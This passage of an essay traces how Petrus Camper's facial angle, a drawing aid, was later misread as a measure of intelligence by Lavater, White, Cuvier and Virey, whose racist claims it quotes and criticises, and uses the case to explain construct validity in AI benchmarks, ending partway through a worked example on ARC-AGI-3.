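# Camper's facial angle and the validity of AI capability scores

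## What Camper measured, and the terms needed to judge it

The facial angle is the angle, on a human face seen in profile, between a line from the forehead to the front teeth or upper lip and a roughly horizontal line through the opening of the ear. Petrus Camper (1722–1789), a Dutch anatomist, devised it in the 1760s as an aid to drawing. He presented it to the drawing academy in Amsterdam in August 1770, and his son published the full treatise in 1791. Within a generation, naturalists were treating the angle as a measure of intelligence and ranking peoples by it, an inference that was false and harmful.

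People who evaluate AI systems face the same kind of problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers, customers and regulators often take a model's score as evidence about its reasoning, general capability or safety, none of which anyone can observe directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. More than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they tested, or no definition at all. For a little less than half, the developers had published neither an argument nor any evidence that the score tracked what was being tested. The facial angle is a helpful comparison because nobody now defends the later reading of it, which makes it easier to examine calmly how people came to use a careful measurement to support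 a claim it had no bearing on.

### The painter's problem

Camper drew and modelled in clay as a child and took up oil painting at sixteen. In *The Works of the Late Professor Camper*, translated into English by the physician Thomas Cogan, he recalls that when he was eighteen, his teacher asked him to copy a painting that included an African man. The figure had black skin but European features, which bothered him, and he gave up the copy. He then looked at how the Magi were drawn in prints after Guido Reni, Rubens and others, and again found European heads coloured black. Only one engraver, Cornelis Visscher, seemed to him to have looked at real Africans.

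The drawing manuals of the day taught pupils to begin every head with an oval, divide it into four nose-lengths of height and five eye-widths of breadth, and fit the face to the grid. Camper could never draw a satisfactory head that way, and anatomy showed him why. As professor of anatomy in Amsterdam, he sawed a number of human and animal heads down the middle. He found that the brain cavity was in general very uniform, but that the position of the upper and lower jaws varied and accounted for the most striking differences between heads. So by Camper's own account, his angle chiefly reflected the position of the jaws, whose forward projection anthropologists later named prognathism.

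Camper got the idea of the line when he set side by side the skulls of an African, an ape and a Kalmyk, one of a Mongol people of the steppe near the Caspian Sea. A single line along the forehead and upper lip seemed to capture how the three differed. He then tried tilting the line on paper. When he tilted it forwards he got the face of an ancient statue, and when he tilted it backwards he got an African face, then an ape, a dog and a snipe.

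Albrecht Dürer drew lines similar to Camper's in the sixteenth century, though on faces rather than skulls and without measuring any angle, according to Sommer (2024) in *Esthetics, Diagrammatics, and Metrics*, a history of early physical anthropology. In 1764, the French naturalist Louis Daubenton published a different skull angle to compare humans with animals, but he did not divide humans into groups. Camper added a single figure, in degrees, for comparing human skulls with one another. He used the term *linea facialis*, or facial line. His successors introduced the term "facial angle", according to the historian Miriam Claude Meijer in *Petrus Camper (1722-1789)*.

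### How to draw the two lines

A reader can reproduce the construction with a pencil, a ruler and a side view of a head.

1. Mark the bottom of the nose, where it meets the upper lip, and the opening of the ear. Rule a line through both points and turn the paper until the line lies level.
2. Mark the place where the upper and lower front teeth meet. On a living face this is roughly where the lips close.
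3. From that place rule a second line upwards, along the bone of the nose, to the forehead. This is the facial line.
4. The two lines cross just below the nose. Measure the angle between them on the side that faces the ear.

An upright face gives 90 degrees. The angle is smaller if the jaws come forward or the forehead slopes back, and it exceeds 90 if the forehead overhangs the mouth. These differences are small in absolute terms. If the forehead is ten centimetres above the level line, a facial line at 80 degrees puts it about 1.8 centimetres behind the base of the line, and one at 70 degrees about 3.6 centimetres.

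To draw skulls, Camper built a square table with an upright frame, bored holes along the frame's laths, and strung threads through them so that he could stretch a straight line in any direction in front of a skull. He looked with only one eye and moved it so that it always directly faced the point he was drawing, as an architect does when drawing an elevation. An ordinary perspective view, taken from one fixed spot, would have distorted the proportions.

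These are the angles he gives:

| Head | Facial angle |
|---|---|
| Tailed monkey | 42° |
| Larger ape, from Borneo | 47° |
| Young orangutan | 58° |
| Angolan boy | 70° |
| Kalmyk | 70° |
| Chinese man | 75° |
| European | 80° |
| Roman art | 95° |
| Greek art | 100° |

Camper concluded from the human skulls that the facial line in nature runs from 70 to 80 degrees. He had few skulls to go on, and a Tahitian one that he sketched at Oxford fell outside this range. Its facial line was upright, which would be 90 degrees. He remarked that this might be an accident and left his range as it was.

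Camper attributed every angle above 80 degrees to art. His Greek and Roman angles come from statues, engraved gems and coins, and he doubted that even the Greeks had living models for a profile of 100 degrees. To see how they might have arrived at it, he redrew his European skull with the facial line tilted forward to 90 degrees, then 95 and 100, adjusting the rest of the head to match. The crown rose, the back of the head shortened, and at 100 degrees the eyes were exactly halfway between crown and chin, as they are in the ancient statues he admired. Roman artists had stopped at 95 degrees, which he liked less. Past 100 degrees, the head lost its proportions and began to look like that of someone with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that swells the skull.

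He thought optics explained why the Greeks wanted such a head. Suppose a statue stands on a pedestal, with the viewer's eye level with its feet and as far away as the statue is tall. The lowest eighth of the statue fills an angle of arctan(1/8) at the eye, about 7.1 degrees, while the highest eighth, the head, fills arctan(1) − arctan(7/8), about 3.8 degrees. The head therefore looks about half as tall as an equal length of leg at the statue's base. Camper believed that ancient sculptors had altered their proportions to correct for such effects, and that the beauty critics called "ideal" was essentially a set of these corrections.

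Besides the angle, Camper compared the distance from the teeth to the ear with the distance from the ear to the back of the head (nearly equal in his European, 16 to 5 in the tailed monkey). He also drew the heads from the front and measured the cheekbones, eye sockets and nostrils. He was interested in how the parts depend on each other. If the jaws sit further forward, the lips must be longer to cover the teeth, and the nose, though no smaller, seems pressed in. To demonstrate this, he invited readers to sketch an African profile, rule a facial line at 85 degrees across it, and redraw the nose, lips and chin to suit, which produced a European profile. They could then cover either outline with their fingertips and watch the face change. This was a practical tool for a painter who wanted to stop giving everyone a European head.

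### What he thought about the people he measured

Camper also used the demonstration to rebut a common explanation for facial features unfamiliar to Europeans. Many learned Europeans, including the naturalist Buffon, believed that midwives had pressed the noses flat, or that babies had flattened them by bumping against their mothers' backs. Meijer explains that this belief was insulting because it implied that such faces were too ugly to be natural, and because Christians associated tampering with the body with sin. Camper answered that the shape of the jaw was enough to explain the nose and lips. He asked how Europeans would like it if an African or Kalmyk philosopher gravely reported that European midwives pull babies' noses to make them long.

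Camper held that all humans descend from a single pair, and that climate, food and custom had produced the differences among them. He had argued this publicly well before the drawing lectures, in a 1764 lecture on the origin and colour of Black people. *Petrus Camper*, an introduction to his work on the historical texts website Theories of Race, includes an English version of the lecture. The Berlin anatomist Meckel had written in 1757 that Africans seemed to be a different species because their blood and brains were black. Camper replied that he had dissected an Angolan boy in Amsterdam in 1758 and found blood very like a European's and a brain as white or whiter. He had also compared the body, part by part, with a published anatomy of an ape, and found no part closer to the ape's than a white man's was. He ended by asking his listeners to hold out "the hand of brotherhood".

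Camper was something of a relativist about beauty. Meijer reports his view that what people find beautiful or ugly depends on habit or familiarity, and in the treatise Camper says that a Kalmyk's build must displease "our eyes" because they are used to taller people. But he was inconsistent, since in the same book he calls Europeans and their nearer neighbours the most elegantly formed of peoples and repeats without protest the opinion that Kalmyks are the ugliest.

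Theories of Race states that Camper also made no attempt to assess the intelligence or moral character of the peoples he studied, and nothing in his account of the angle contradicts this. He does mention mental faculties in a passage on skulls from the Caribbean and from Nootka Sound, on the Pacific coast of North America, whose foreheads seemed to have been flattened in infancy. He wrote that if this was really the custom there, it was surprising that it did not injure the mind. The remark suggests that he did not infer intelligence from the slope of a forehead.

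Camper kept his skulls on a shelf in a row that ran from apes through Africans and Asians to Europeans, and he found the arrangement "amusing to contemplate". His first plate shows a monkey, an orangutan, the Angolan boy and the Kalmyk side by side. He wrote that the facial line showed "the degree of similarity" between an African head and an ape's, and that a face with an angle below 70 degrees begins to look like a monkey's. His African and his Kalmyk both measured 70, which put them on the border. Yet examining the same Angolan boy's body, part by part, had convinced him that an African is no nearer to an ape than a European is.

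Historians judge this differently. Meijer calls the positions that came to bear Camper's name "diametrically opposed" to his own. Sommer notes that Camper said the likeness to apes vanished once one looked at other parts of the head or body, but also that his diagrams made the African skull appear to approach the ape. In *Anthropology, Race, and Englishness*, a review of Meijer's book on Camper, Barnard (2002) accepts that Camper did not believe in racial superiority, but adds "at least not in the same sense as later writers". The more cautious judgement seems right. Camper was clear and, for his time, outspoken on common descent, but later readers could find the sequence from ape to European already in his plates, with a number for each step.

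### Construct, proxy, reliability, validity

To say exactly what went wrong afterwards takes a few terms from psychological testing.

A construct is a trait, such as intelligence, reasoning ability or safety, that people can't observe directly and infer from what they can observe. The standard account comes from the work of an American Psychological Association committee on what researchers should establish about a test before publishing it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) developed the committee's main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defining a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies this definition to AI models, where the postulated attribute is a capability that people believe a model has.

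A proxy is a quantity that someone measures in place of the one that matters. Some proxies work very well, and Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature. People first knew heat by touch, and a column of mercury does not look hot. But the column rose and fell with the heat people felt, different observers agreed on the reading, and it revealed regularities that touch could not, such as the steady melting point of a given material. Eventually physicists had a theory of moving particles that explained why mercury expands with heat. By then the thermometer had become a better guide than touch, which people had first used to check it. They had come to trust it through a long series of results, any of which could have gone the other way.

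Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. If two assistants place the same skull in Camper's frame and both read 70 degrees, the measurement is reliable to that extent. Their agreement doesn't establish what the angle means. Head size can also be measured reliably with a good tape, but an employer would be foolish to use it to choose whom to hire.

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl use an invented example to show when the question of construct validity arises. A test, X, correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two quantities rise and fall together.) If the researcher reports only the correlation and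 the conditions of the study, there is no interpretation to dispute. But if the researcher says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic may answer that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students sweat over failure too. Choosing between these interpretations requires more evidence. The evidence would favor anxiety over ambition if X also correlated 0.45 with how tense fraternity brothers judge the students to be, 0.55 with how badly their thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but had almost no correlation with their social class or career aims.

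The example also illustrates Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from the laws, however rough, that connect it to other things, at least some of them observable. Researchers must be able to name some of these connections to find out whether they are wrong, and they must give up their claim about the construct if its predictions keep failing. Even if the predictions succeed, researchers can at best adopt the construct, not prove it correct.

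Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of a number, not to the number itself. Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score may support one inference well and another not at all, so it makes little sense to ask whether the facial angle is valid without specifying what someone is inferring from it.

The Angolan boy's skull has a facial angle of 70 degrees. As a description of how the profile slopes, this figure needs only careful measurement, because the slope is visible and the two lines define the angle. As a guide for painters it needs a little more support, which Camper supplied, since anyone can draw the head and compare it with a sitter. Camper also wrote that, if asked what a fine face is, we may answer that it is one with a facial line at 100 degrees. That is a claim about a construct, beauty, and its support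 is thin, consisting of his own eye and the taste of Greek sculptors as he understood it. It also fits badly with his belief that taste comes from habit. Other people read the angle as a measure of intelligence, and Camper's measurements gave that reading even less support.

Some theorists want a stricter definition of validity. The psychometrician Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This makes validity a fact about the world rather than a balance of evidence, and so hard to establish. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) works from this definition in its audit of HarmBench, an AI safety benchmark made up of harmful requests that evaluators use to see whether a model will refuse. If "harmful refusal" were one trait, a single underlying dimension should account for the pattern of the models' responses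 across the collection. In the pool of models the audit examined, it did not. An evaluator can still correctly report how many of the requests a given model refused, but the audit's result counts against treating that total as a measure of one disposition that some models have more of than others.

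## How the angle came to stand for intelligence

Camper died two years before his treatise came out, and he gave readers no way to infer the quality of a mind from the shape of a profile, but they soon devised their own. Blanckaert (1987), in *Les vicissitudes de l'angle facial et les debuts de la craniometrie (1765-1875)*, argues that between Camper and the French anatomist Georges Cuvier, the methods of measurement changed less than the interpretation did. Between the 1770s and the 1820s, a Swiss pastor, a Manchester surgeon, two young naturalists in Paris and a French pharmacist did most of the reinterpreting.

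### From a frog to Apollo

Johann Caspar Lavater (1741–1801), a pastor in Zurich with no training in medicine or natural history, made physiognomy, the reading of character from the face, fashionable across Europe. His *Physiognomische Fragmente* came out in four volumes between 1775 and 1778, and by 1810 it had appeared in 57 editions in six languages, according to DeCaroli's *The Greek Profile* (2006). Lavater taught that appearance faithfully expresses character, and that beauty and ugliness express virtue and vice. Anyone who believed this could infer a poor mind from a sloping face without further argument.

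Lavater's most memorable illustration is a series of twenty-four profiles in which a frog's head gradually becomes the head of Apollo. According to Public Domain Review's *Between Frogs and Gods*, the earliest engraving is dated 1777, Lavater ordered a set of etchings in 1795 and then rejected them, and the text and pictures appeared only in 1802 and 1803, after his death. The printed series therefore came too late to have prompted the other early writers on the angle, but the *Fragmente* had been spreading the principle behind it for twenty years.

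In the text to the series, Lavater gave the frog an angle of 25 degrees, the average Chinese forehead 75 and the average European one 80. Heads below 70, he wrote, soon lose all resemblance to humanity. Blanckaert recounts that Lavater also graded the figures' minds, with humanity beginning at the twelfth figure, at little more than 60 degrees. The fifteenth, at 70, has all the attributes of human nature, the sixteenth rises gradually towards reason, the seventeenth is more intelligent, and the eighteenth has traces of judgement. Camper's Angolan boy and his Kalmyk both had angles of 70 degrees, so Lavater's scale put them just below the point where reason starts.

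Lavater had measured almost nothing. An artist made each of the twenty-four heads by adjusting the one next to it, so most of them belong to no creature that ever lived. A draughtsman can join any two outlines this way, so the smoothness of the series is evidence only of drawing skill. Lavater's angle also differed from Camper's. Its point was at the tip of the nose, and its sides ran to the outer corner of the eye and the corner of the mouth. He said he had used it long before he heard of Camper's idea, but he treated the two as interchangeable because he thought a sharper angle of either kind marked a creature as closer to the animals and less capable of achieving anything.

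Lavater denied that one species could ever turn into another, though few people would have guessed this from the plates. The art historian David Bindman, quoted in Public Domain Review, describes him as hostile to any suggestion of a continuum between animal and human.

### White fills in the gaps

Charles White (1728–1813), a respected Manchester surgeon, got his idea of gradation in nature from a row of skulls arranged by the anatomist John Hunter. The row began with a European, an Asian, an American and an African, then continued with a monkey and so on to a dog. In the extracts printed in Theories of Race's *Charles White*, White recalls that the steps were "so exceedingly gradual and regular" that each skull differed equally from the next. He supposed that nature had other such gradations and looked for them. He read his findings to the Literary and Philosophical Society of Manchester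 in 1795 and published them in 1799.

Camper had given one figure for each skull, but White suggested in a footnote that the angle might "perhaps" fall within ranges. The names of the human groups below follow his division.

| Group | Camper's skulls | White's range |
|---|---|---|
| European | 80° | 90–80° |
| Asian | 75° (Chinese), 70° (Kalmyk) | 80–75° |
| American | no figure | 75–70° |
| African | 70° | 70–60° |
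| Orangutan | 58° | 60–50° |
| Common monkey | 42° | 50–40° |

Camper's measurements do not support the ranges in the right-hand column. His Angolan skull is at the very top of White's African range, and no skull on his list falls in the ten degrees below it, which cover most of the distance to the orangutan. White also assigned living Europeans the angles from 80 to 90 degrees, which Camper had reserved for art. The Kalmyk skull falls outside White's Asian range. Each range starts exactly where the previous one stops, so the table cannot show a European and an African with the same angle, or a gap between people and apes. White needed to establish by measurement that there was no such overlap or gap, but both results came from the way he laid out the table. He began with "perhaps" but concluded that there was a perfect and regular gradation from the upright face of the European to the level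 face of the woodcock.

The rest of White's book has the same fault in a plainer form. White compared the forearm of a single African skeleton in his museum with that of a European of equal height, found it nearly an inch longer, and noted that apes also have long arms. He went on to compare skin, hair, sweat, brain size, speech and many other traits. He believed that Africans had sharper sight, hearing and smell than Europeans, and better memories, which seemed to contradict his ranking. He answered that animals surpass humans in these traits, so Africans still stood between Europeans and animals. He counted a strong memory as a likeness to horses and dogs, but would presumably have counted a weak one as a lack of intellect, so either finding would have fit his ranking. Cronbach and Meehl require that a claim about a construct be able to fail, which rules out evidence of this kind.

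White offered no test of intellect. "No one will doubt his superiority in intellectual powers", he wrote of the European. He was also vague about the cause, allowing that the difference might come from the quantity of brain "or from any other source". In June 1799 a medical journal called his book, *An Account of the Regular Gradation in Man*, a "classical volume" and praised his candour, but the liberal *Monthly Review* condemned his lecture.

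### Cuvier and Geoffroy supply a reason

In the year White addressed his society, Georges Cuvier (1769–1832) and Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire (1772–1844) published an article on the natural history of orangutans, which mainly sorted apes and monkeys by facial angle. They shifted Camper's lines to more definite points on the skull and replaced his drawings with compass measurements. In a short passage that Blanckaert quotes at length, they also explained why the angle should matter and extended the explanation to people. Their argument has four premises.

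1. The facial angle shows the proportion of the face to the braincase.
2. A larger face means a smaller brain.
3. A larger brain means more intellect.
4. What holds between species of animals also holds between groups of humans.

If all four steps are true, a people with a smaller facial angle has, on the whole, less intellect. The steps connect well enough, so the strength of the argument depends on how well each one is supported.

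The first premise had the most evidence behind it. The facial line does tip backwards when the jaws are large in relation to the forehead, which anyone could check by sawing a skull in half. Cuvier later compared the skull and the face directly, and Sommer reports that the resulting ratio fell from Europeans to Asians to Africans. But the angle can't show which of the two parts has changed. If a head has a forehead ten centimetres above the level line and a facial angle of 80 degrees, moving only the jaws forward by about 1.9 centimetres lowers the angle to 70. That drop equals the difference between Camper's European and his Angolan, and it requires no change in the brain. By 1800 Cuvier recognised that in many mammals and birds, bony outgrowths and air spaces in the forehead spoil the connection between the angle and the brain, but he kept the scale for humans, apes and monkeys.

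Cuvier and Geoffroy needed the second premise, that jaws lengthen into a muzzle at the expense of the forehead and the front of the brain cavity, to exclude the case of the advancing jaw. According to Blanckaert, the later interpretation depended on this trade-off, which was absent from Camper's work. Cuvier defended it on the general grounds that the face holds the organs of sense and chewing, and that an animal has only so much energy to distribute among its organs, so whatever goes to the jaws and nostrils is lost to the brain. This is a plausible postulate, but Camper's sawn skulls already counted against it, because their jaws varied while their brain cavities were uniform.

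The article bases its third premise on the behaviour of apes and monkeys. Orangutans, with their round heads and short, flat faces, "astonish us by their gravity, their skill and their intelligence". Cuvier and Geoffroy found the long-muzzled baboons ugly in shape and disgusting in colour, and saw them as living images of brutality and vice. These are impressions of temperament from two people who had already judged the animals by their looks. The premise is also unclear, because within a few lines they say that a large skull indicates "sensibility", goes with the degree of "intelligence" and accompanies "the faculties of the soul". They don't define any of these or say how an observer would recognise more or less of them.

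In letters of 1790 and 1791, Cuvier had rejected the idea that Africans were intellectually inferior, and thought it unacceptable to attribute such an inferiority to differences in the brain and nerves. The historian Paul Turnbull describes in *Thinking About Craniometry* how Cuvier came to believe during the 1790s that consciousness arises from physical processes in the brain. Because the brain fills the skull exactly, Cuvier took the skull's inner volume as an indicator of intellectual power. Turnbull finds the change puzzling. The belief that the brain produces thought does not settle how much the brain's size matters.

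The fourth premise extends the argument from monkeys to people, and it received the least attention. Cuvier and Geoffroy asserted that the same series of relations appears among human groups as among animal species. Their only support was that, so far as they could see, no people with low foreheads and projecting jaws had ever produced anyone whose mental faculties equalled those of Europeans in general. This is circular, because Europeans were judging achievement by their own standards. Assuming that a relation between species also holds between human groups is a separate, statistical error. Cuvier wrote in 1800 that one could "no longer doubt" that the proportions of the head vary little within each race and noticeably between them. He put the facial angle at 85 degrees for an adult European, 70 for an adult African and 67 for an orangutan. But the orangutan was young, and Cuvier's own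 measurements of people showed that the angle shrinks as a child grows up, so he was comparing adult humans with an ape at the age when it looks most human.

A chain like this weakens with every link, even if each link is sound. If the angle correlated at 0.7 with the proportion of face to braincase, that proportion at 0.7 with brain size, and brain size at 0.7 with intellect (ignoring plus and minus signs), and nothing else connected the angle with intellect, the two would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The angle would then account for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in intellect. Nobody had measured these relationships in 1795, and 0.7 is a generous figure for each.

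The conclusion spread quickly anyway. In 1797 Louis Dufresne, a zoologist at the natural history museum in Paris, wrote that the projection of the muzzle differed less between an orangutan and an African than between an African and a European. Cuvier's three figures gave the same impression, with gaps of three and fifteen degrees respectively. The 1795 article had described the link between skull and mind only as one that "appears" to exist. By 1817 Cuvier was writing of a "cruel law" that seemed to have condemned peoples with a "depressed and compressed cranium" to permanent inferiority.

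### Virey divides humanity in two

Julien-Joseph Virey (1775–1846), a pharmacist and naturalist, published his natural history of the human species at twenty-five and a much larger edition in 1824. He wrote for a wide public and disliked qualifying his claims. According to Blanckaert, Virey treated Camper's angle as an invariable rule that "gives, so to speak, the measure of the relation between thought and physical appetite".

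White had used the angle to arrange a continuous scale, but Virey used it in an encyclopaedia article of 1817 to divide humanity into two species. The first had facial angles of 85 degrees or more and included the peoples he called white, tanned and copper-coloured (Europeans, Asians and Americans). The second had angles below 82 degrees and included Malays, Africans and Papuans. He assigned faces with angles between these ranges to neither species.

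Camper's skulls do not fit this division. His European, at 80 degrees, would belong to Virey's second species, along with the Chinese man at 75 and the Kalmyk at 70, though Virey counted Asians in the first. This is partly because Virey measured a different angle from Camper's, running his lower line from the opening at the base of the skull to the sockets of the upper front teeth. He presented the rule as Camper's, so few readers would have noticed the difference.

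Virey had more anatomy to cite than White. The German anatomist Samuel Thomas Soemmerring had compared African and European bodies in a 1785 essay, and Virey credited him and a colleague with proving that Africans had a narrower brain and thicker nerves at its base. Virey put the difference in skull capacity at one ninth. He argued from this that an organ gains power as it grows, so someone with large nerves and a small brain will feel more and think less. These are Cuvier's second and third premises, but Virey treated them as established anatomical facts. The selections in Theories of Race's *Julien-Joseph Virey, Samuel Thomas von Soemmering* include a passage in which he goes further and claims that peoples with slanting front teeth are timid and cannot pronounce the letter R, while northern nations, who pronounce it easily, are brave.

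That passage comes from a loose English adaptation that J. H. Guenebault published in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1837, when the city had one of the largest slave markets in America. He dedicated the book to the city's Literary and Philosophical Society and complained in the dedication about people who confuse equality with levelling.

### Why people accepted it

Readers could find objections to the angle from the start. In 1795, the year of the orangutan article, the Göttingen anatomist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach pointed out that peoples with quite different skulls can have the same facial angle and that members of a single people can differ widely. He also complained that Camper had not placed his lines consistently. The posthumous edition of Cuvier's anatomy lectures, published in 1837, briefly mentions Blumenbach's criticism and advises against "too absolute" conclusions. Blanckaert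 finds few authors before 1860 who seriously questioned the ranking itself. Critics usually objected to the method of measurement instead.

The angle was attractive because it was a number. Cuvier and Geoffroy's procedure used compasses and a triangle constructed on paper, and seemed to leave nothing to the observer's judgement or drawing. DeCaroli finds a similar appeal in the philosophy of art. In the 1750s the art historian Johann Winckelmann treated the beauty of Greek statues as something that no formula could express. Some seventy years later Hegel explained the same beauty with Camper's angle and Lavater's types. Because the angle was exact, readers treated the statement about intellect as exact too, although nobody had measured intellect.

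Pictures did as much as measurements to make the angle stand for intelligence. White copied Camper's series of heads into a folding plate that ran from the European to the snipe. A plate in Virey's 1824 edition went from an orangutan through an African to the Apollo Belvedere, a much-admired ancient statue, and Josiah Nott included a version of it in the American work *Types of Mankind* (1854). Sommer notes that later authors often reproduced Camper's first two plates out of context, with changes that made them look more racist. Readers who knew only the plates would not have seen Camper's caveat about the likeness to apes.

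Few people were reading Camper in the 1820s and 1830s. His dissertation had lost much of its standing after Blumenbach's attack, and anatomists took their account of the angle from Cuvier's lectures. Blanckaert names Jules Cloquet, William Lawrence, Pierre-Nicolas Gerdy and the English ethnologist James Cowles Prichard among those who borrowed from Cuvier or cited him. Cuvier was the leading comparative anatomist of his day, and his endorsement protected a measurement that might not have survived on its merits. The angle kept Camper's name but took on Cuvier's meaning, and throughout the century critics attacked Camper for a doctrine that belonged to his successors. Even Prichard, who opposed racial ranking, thought Camper had built a scale of beauty and intelligence.

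The angle also suited the old idea of a ladder or chain of beings, in which every creature has its place between the lowest and the most perfect. White's book belongs to this tradition and descends from people through ostriches, eels and truffles to air and fire. Blanckaert adds a subtler reason why the ladder appealed to polygenists, who believed that human groups had separate origins. If Africans and Europeans were different species, each with its own nature, opponents could ask on what basis anyone compared them, or even spoke of a science of man. A single scale in degrees gave polygenists a basis for comparison, so they could insist that the groups were separate and still rank them.

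Familiar prejudice made the weak premises hard to see. Cuvier and Geoffroy remarked that people were so used to linking the proportions of the head to the qualities of the mind that the rules of physiognomy had become common opinion, and they seem to have counted this in their favour. But the opinion may have been common because Lavater's work on physiognomy was so widely read, having gone through 57 editions. A measurement that agrees with a belief adds little support for it when the belief has guided what people measure and how they interpret the result.

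Phrenologists claimed to read separate mental faculties from the surface of the skull. Turnbull credits their movement with much of the angle's early success, because they reported smaller angles in African skulls and inferred less room for the higher faculties. But their founder, Franz Joseph Gall, came to reject the angle. In an 1825 work, he wrote that he knew several Africans with very prominent jaws and distinguished minds, and that naturalists ought to give up Camper's line. Both accounts can be true if Gall's followers kept using the angle after he rejected it.

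Finally, the ranking helped Europeans defend the colonial system. Blanckaert connects its success with the 1790s, when enslaved people in the Caribbean rose against their masters and a theory of natural inequality let Europeans explain the troubles without blaming that system. Not all the naturalists wanted the ranking used this way. White called the slave trade indefensible on any hypothesis and argued that laws should not give a Newton more freedom than a person of lesser abilities. Virey also spoke against the trade. Reynaud-Paligot (2020), in *Anthropologie raciale et savoirs biologiques*, contrasts most French naturalists, who opposed slavery, with the Americans Nott, George Gliddon and Samuel George Morton, who in her account used racial inequality to argue for keeping it. Guenebault's adaptation shows that an author's own opinion had little effect on how the book was used in Charleston.

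### Camper's share of the blame

Historians who hold Camper responsible start from his ideal of beauty. Jean Boissel argued in 1972 that Camper had measured all peoples against a European standard of beauty, and so had given later racial classifications the idea that beauty is a mark of superiority. In 1987 Louis Sala-Molins placed him in a line of authors, ending with Cuvier, who gave scientific form to an equation of blackness with physical and moral ugliness. Blanckaert rejects the charge because Camper's ideal described statues, and on Camper's own scale Europeans were closer to Africans than to the Greek gods. Pol-Pierre Gossiaux, whom Blanckaert cites with approval, goes further and maintains that Camper did the research to show that the European concept of beauty was relative.

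Two of Camper's lesser-known works support the defence. In his 1782 study of the orangutan, he drew the facial line of an African on one plate so that readers could better see the distance between human and ape. In a lecture on physical beauty, which his son published in 1792, he said that Europeans and Chinese both flatter themselves that they are the most beautiful people, and that self-love makes everyone prefer their own form. He thought the sense of moral beauty, by contrast, was innate and the same in every nation. Lavater's principle that the face expresses the worth of the soul is not part of this view.

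Meijer also blames later users, who took the profiles out of context and ignored the accompanying front views. She quotes the art historian Martin Kemp, who observed in 1999 that Darwin's theory gave the sequence a further meaning. Once people believed that species had developed from one another, a row of heads from ape to European looked chronological, and Camper's African could seem to represent an earlier stage of evolution.

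Camper stated none of the four premises, so the inference to intelligence was not his. His smaller fault was the way he presented the likeness between an African's head and an ape's. Blanckaert calls the wording very clumsy, which seems about right, though the row of heads was as much at fault as the words. Ignorance of Camper's views explains only some of what followed. White quoted Camper's belief that all humans descend from one pair, but asked what Camper would have said had he known about the length of African forearms, and went on using Camper's angles.

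## Stating what a benchmark score is supposed to show

Cuvier and Geoffroy's argument from the facial angle to intellect was bad, but a critic can list its steps, and listing them is enough to expose the weak ones. AI scores seldom come with such a list. A developer announces a percentage, and commentators describe it as progress in reasoning or a milestone towards general intelligence, usually without anyone stating what would have to be true for the percentage to support that description.

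### Kane's method

The usual way to state what a score is supposed to show comes from educational testing, in Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Specialists already agreed that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score. Their professional standards explained at length how to collect various kinds of evidence, but gave little help in deciding which kinds a particular test needed. Kane worried that researchers would collect whatever evidence was easiest and stop there, and he set out to solve this problem.

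In his solution, the researcher first writes an interpretive argument, which states every inference and assumption between the score and the conclusion, and then a validity argument, which weighs the evidence for each one. The interpretive argument determines what evidence to look for, and the most important evidence concerns the assumptions that look most doubtful at the start. Most nineteenth-century critics of the facial angle instead disputed the measurement and did not challenge the weakest premises.

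AI researchers have borrowed the method several times. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) applied it to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, after noting that testers had used it for language tests and clinical exams but not for machines. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adopts it for machine-learning benchmarks in general, because its concern is what people may infer from a score. When the conclusion is that a model is generally capable, the interpretive argument usually has four links:

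1. These answers were correct.
2. The model would do as well on similar tasks.
3. It has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to test.
4. It is generally capable.

Each claim goes further than the one before it and needs evidence of its own.

### A worked example

In September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When the benchmark came out in March, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 per cent.

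The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives the rules. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Without instructions or a stated goal, the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use this knowledge in levels that get harder.

#### These answers were correct

The evidence here is very good. The games are computer programs that log every action and detect when a level is complete, so no judge has to decide whether an answer was right. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model took compared with a human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level. With a baseline of 10, a model that takes 20 actions gets 25 per cent and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels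 also count for more. In a game of five levels, the last one contributes a third of the score and the first a fifteenth.

Anyone checking the score therefore has to check the baseline too. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is the upper-median action count among those who finished it. A game qualified if two of the ten finished every level, so the baseline for a hard level may depend on two people. The technical report also gives 115 per cent as the most a level can earn, but the formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132 per cent. This discrepancy matters little, because no game can score more than 100 per cent overall.

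A customer would want to know how a model reached its total score, because different results can produce the same total. In a simpler setup, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it selected, the same model scored 62.7 per cent. A model could get that score by finishing every level with about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in five games out of eight and making no progress in the other three.

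*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) warns that a score can reflect only the properties someone checked. If a grader checks only whether a script runs, the score is no evidence about the records that should accompany it. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game, but the score doesn't take that cost into account.

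#### The model would do as well on similar tasks

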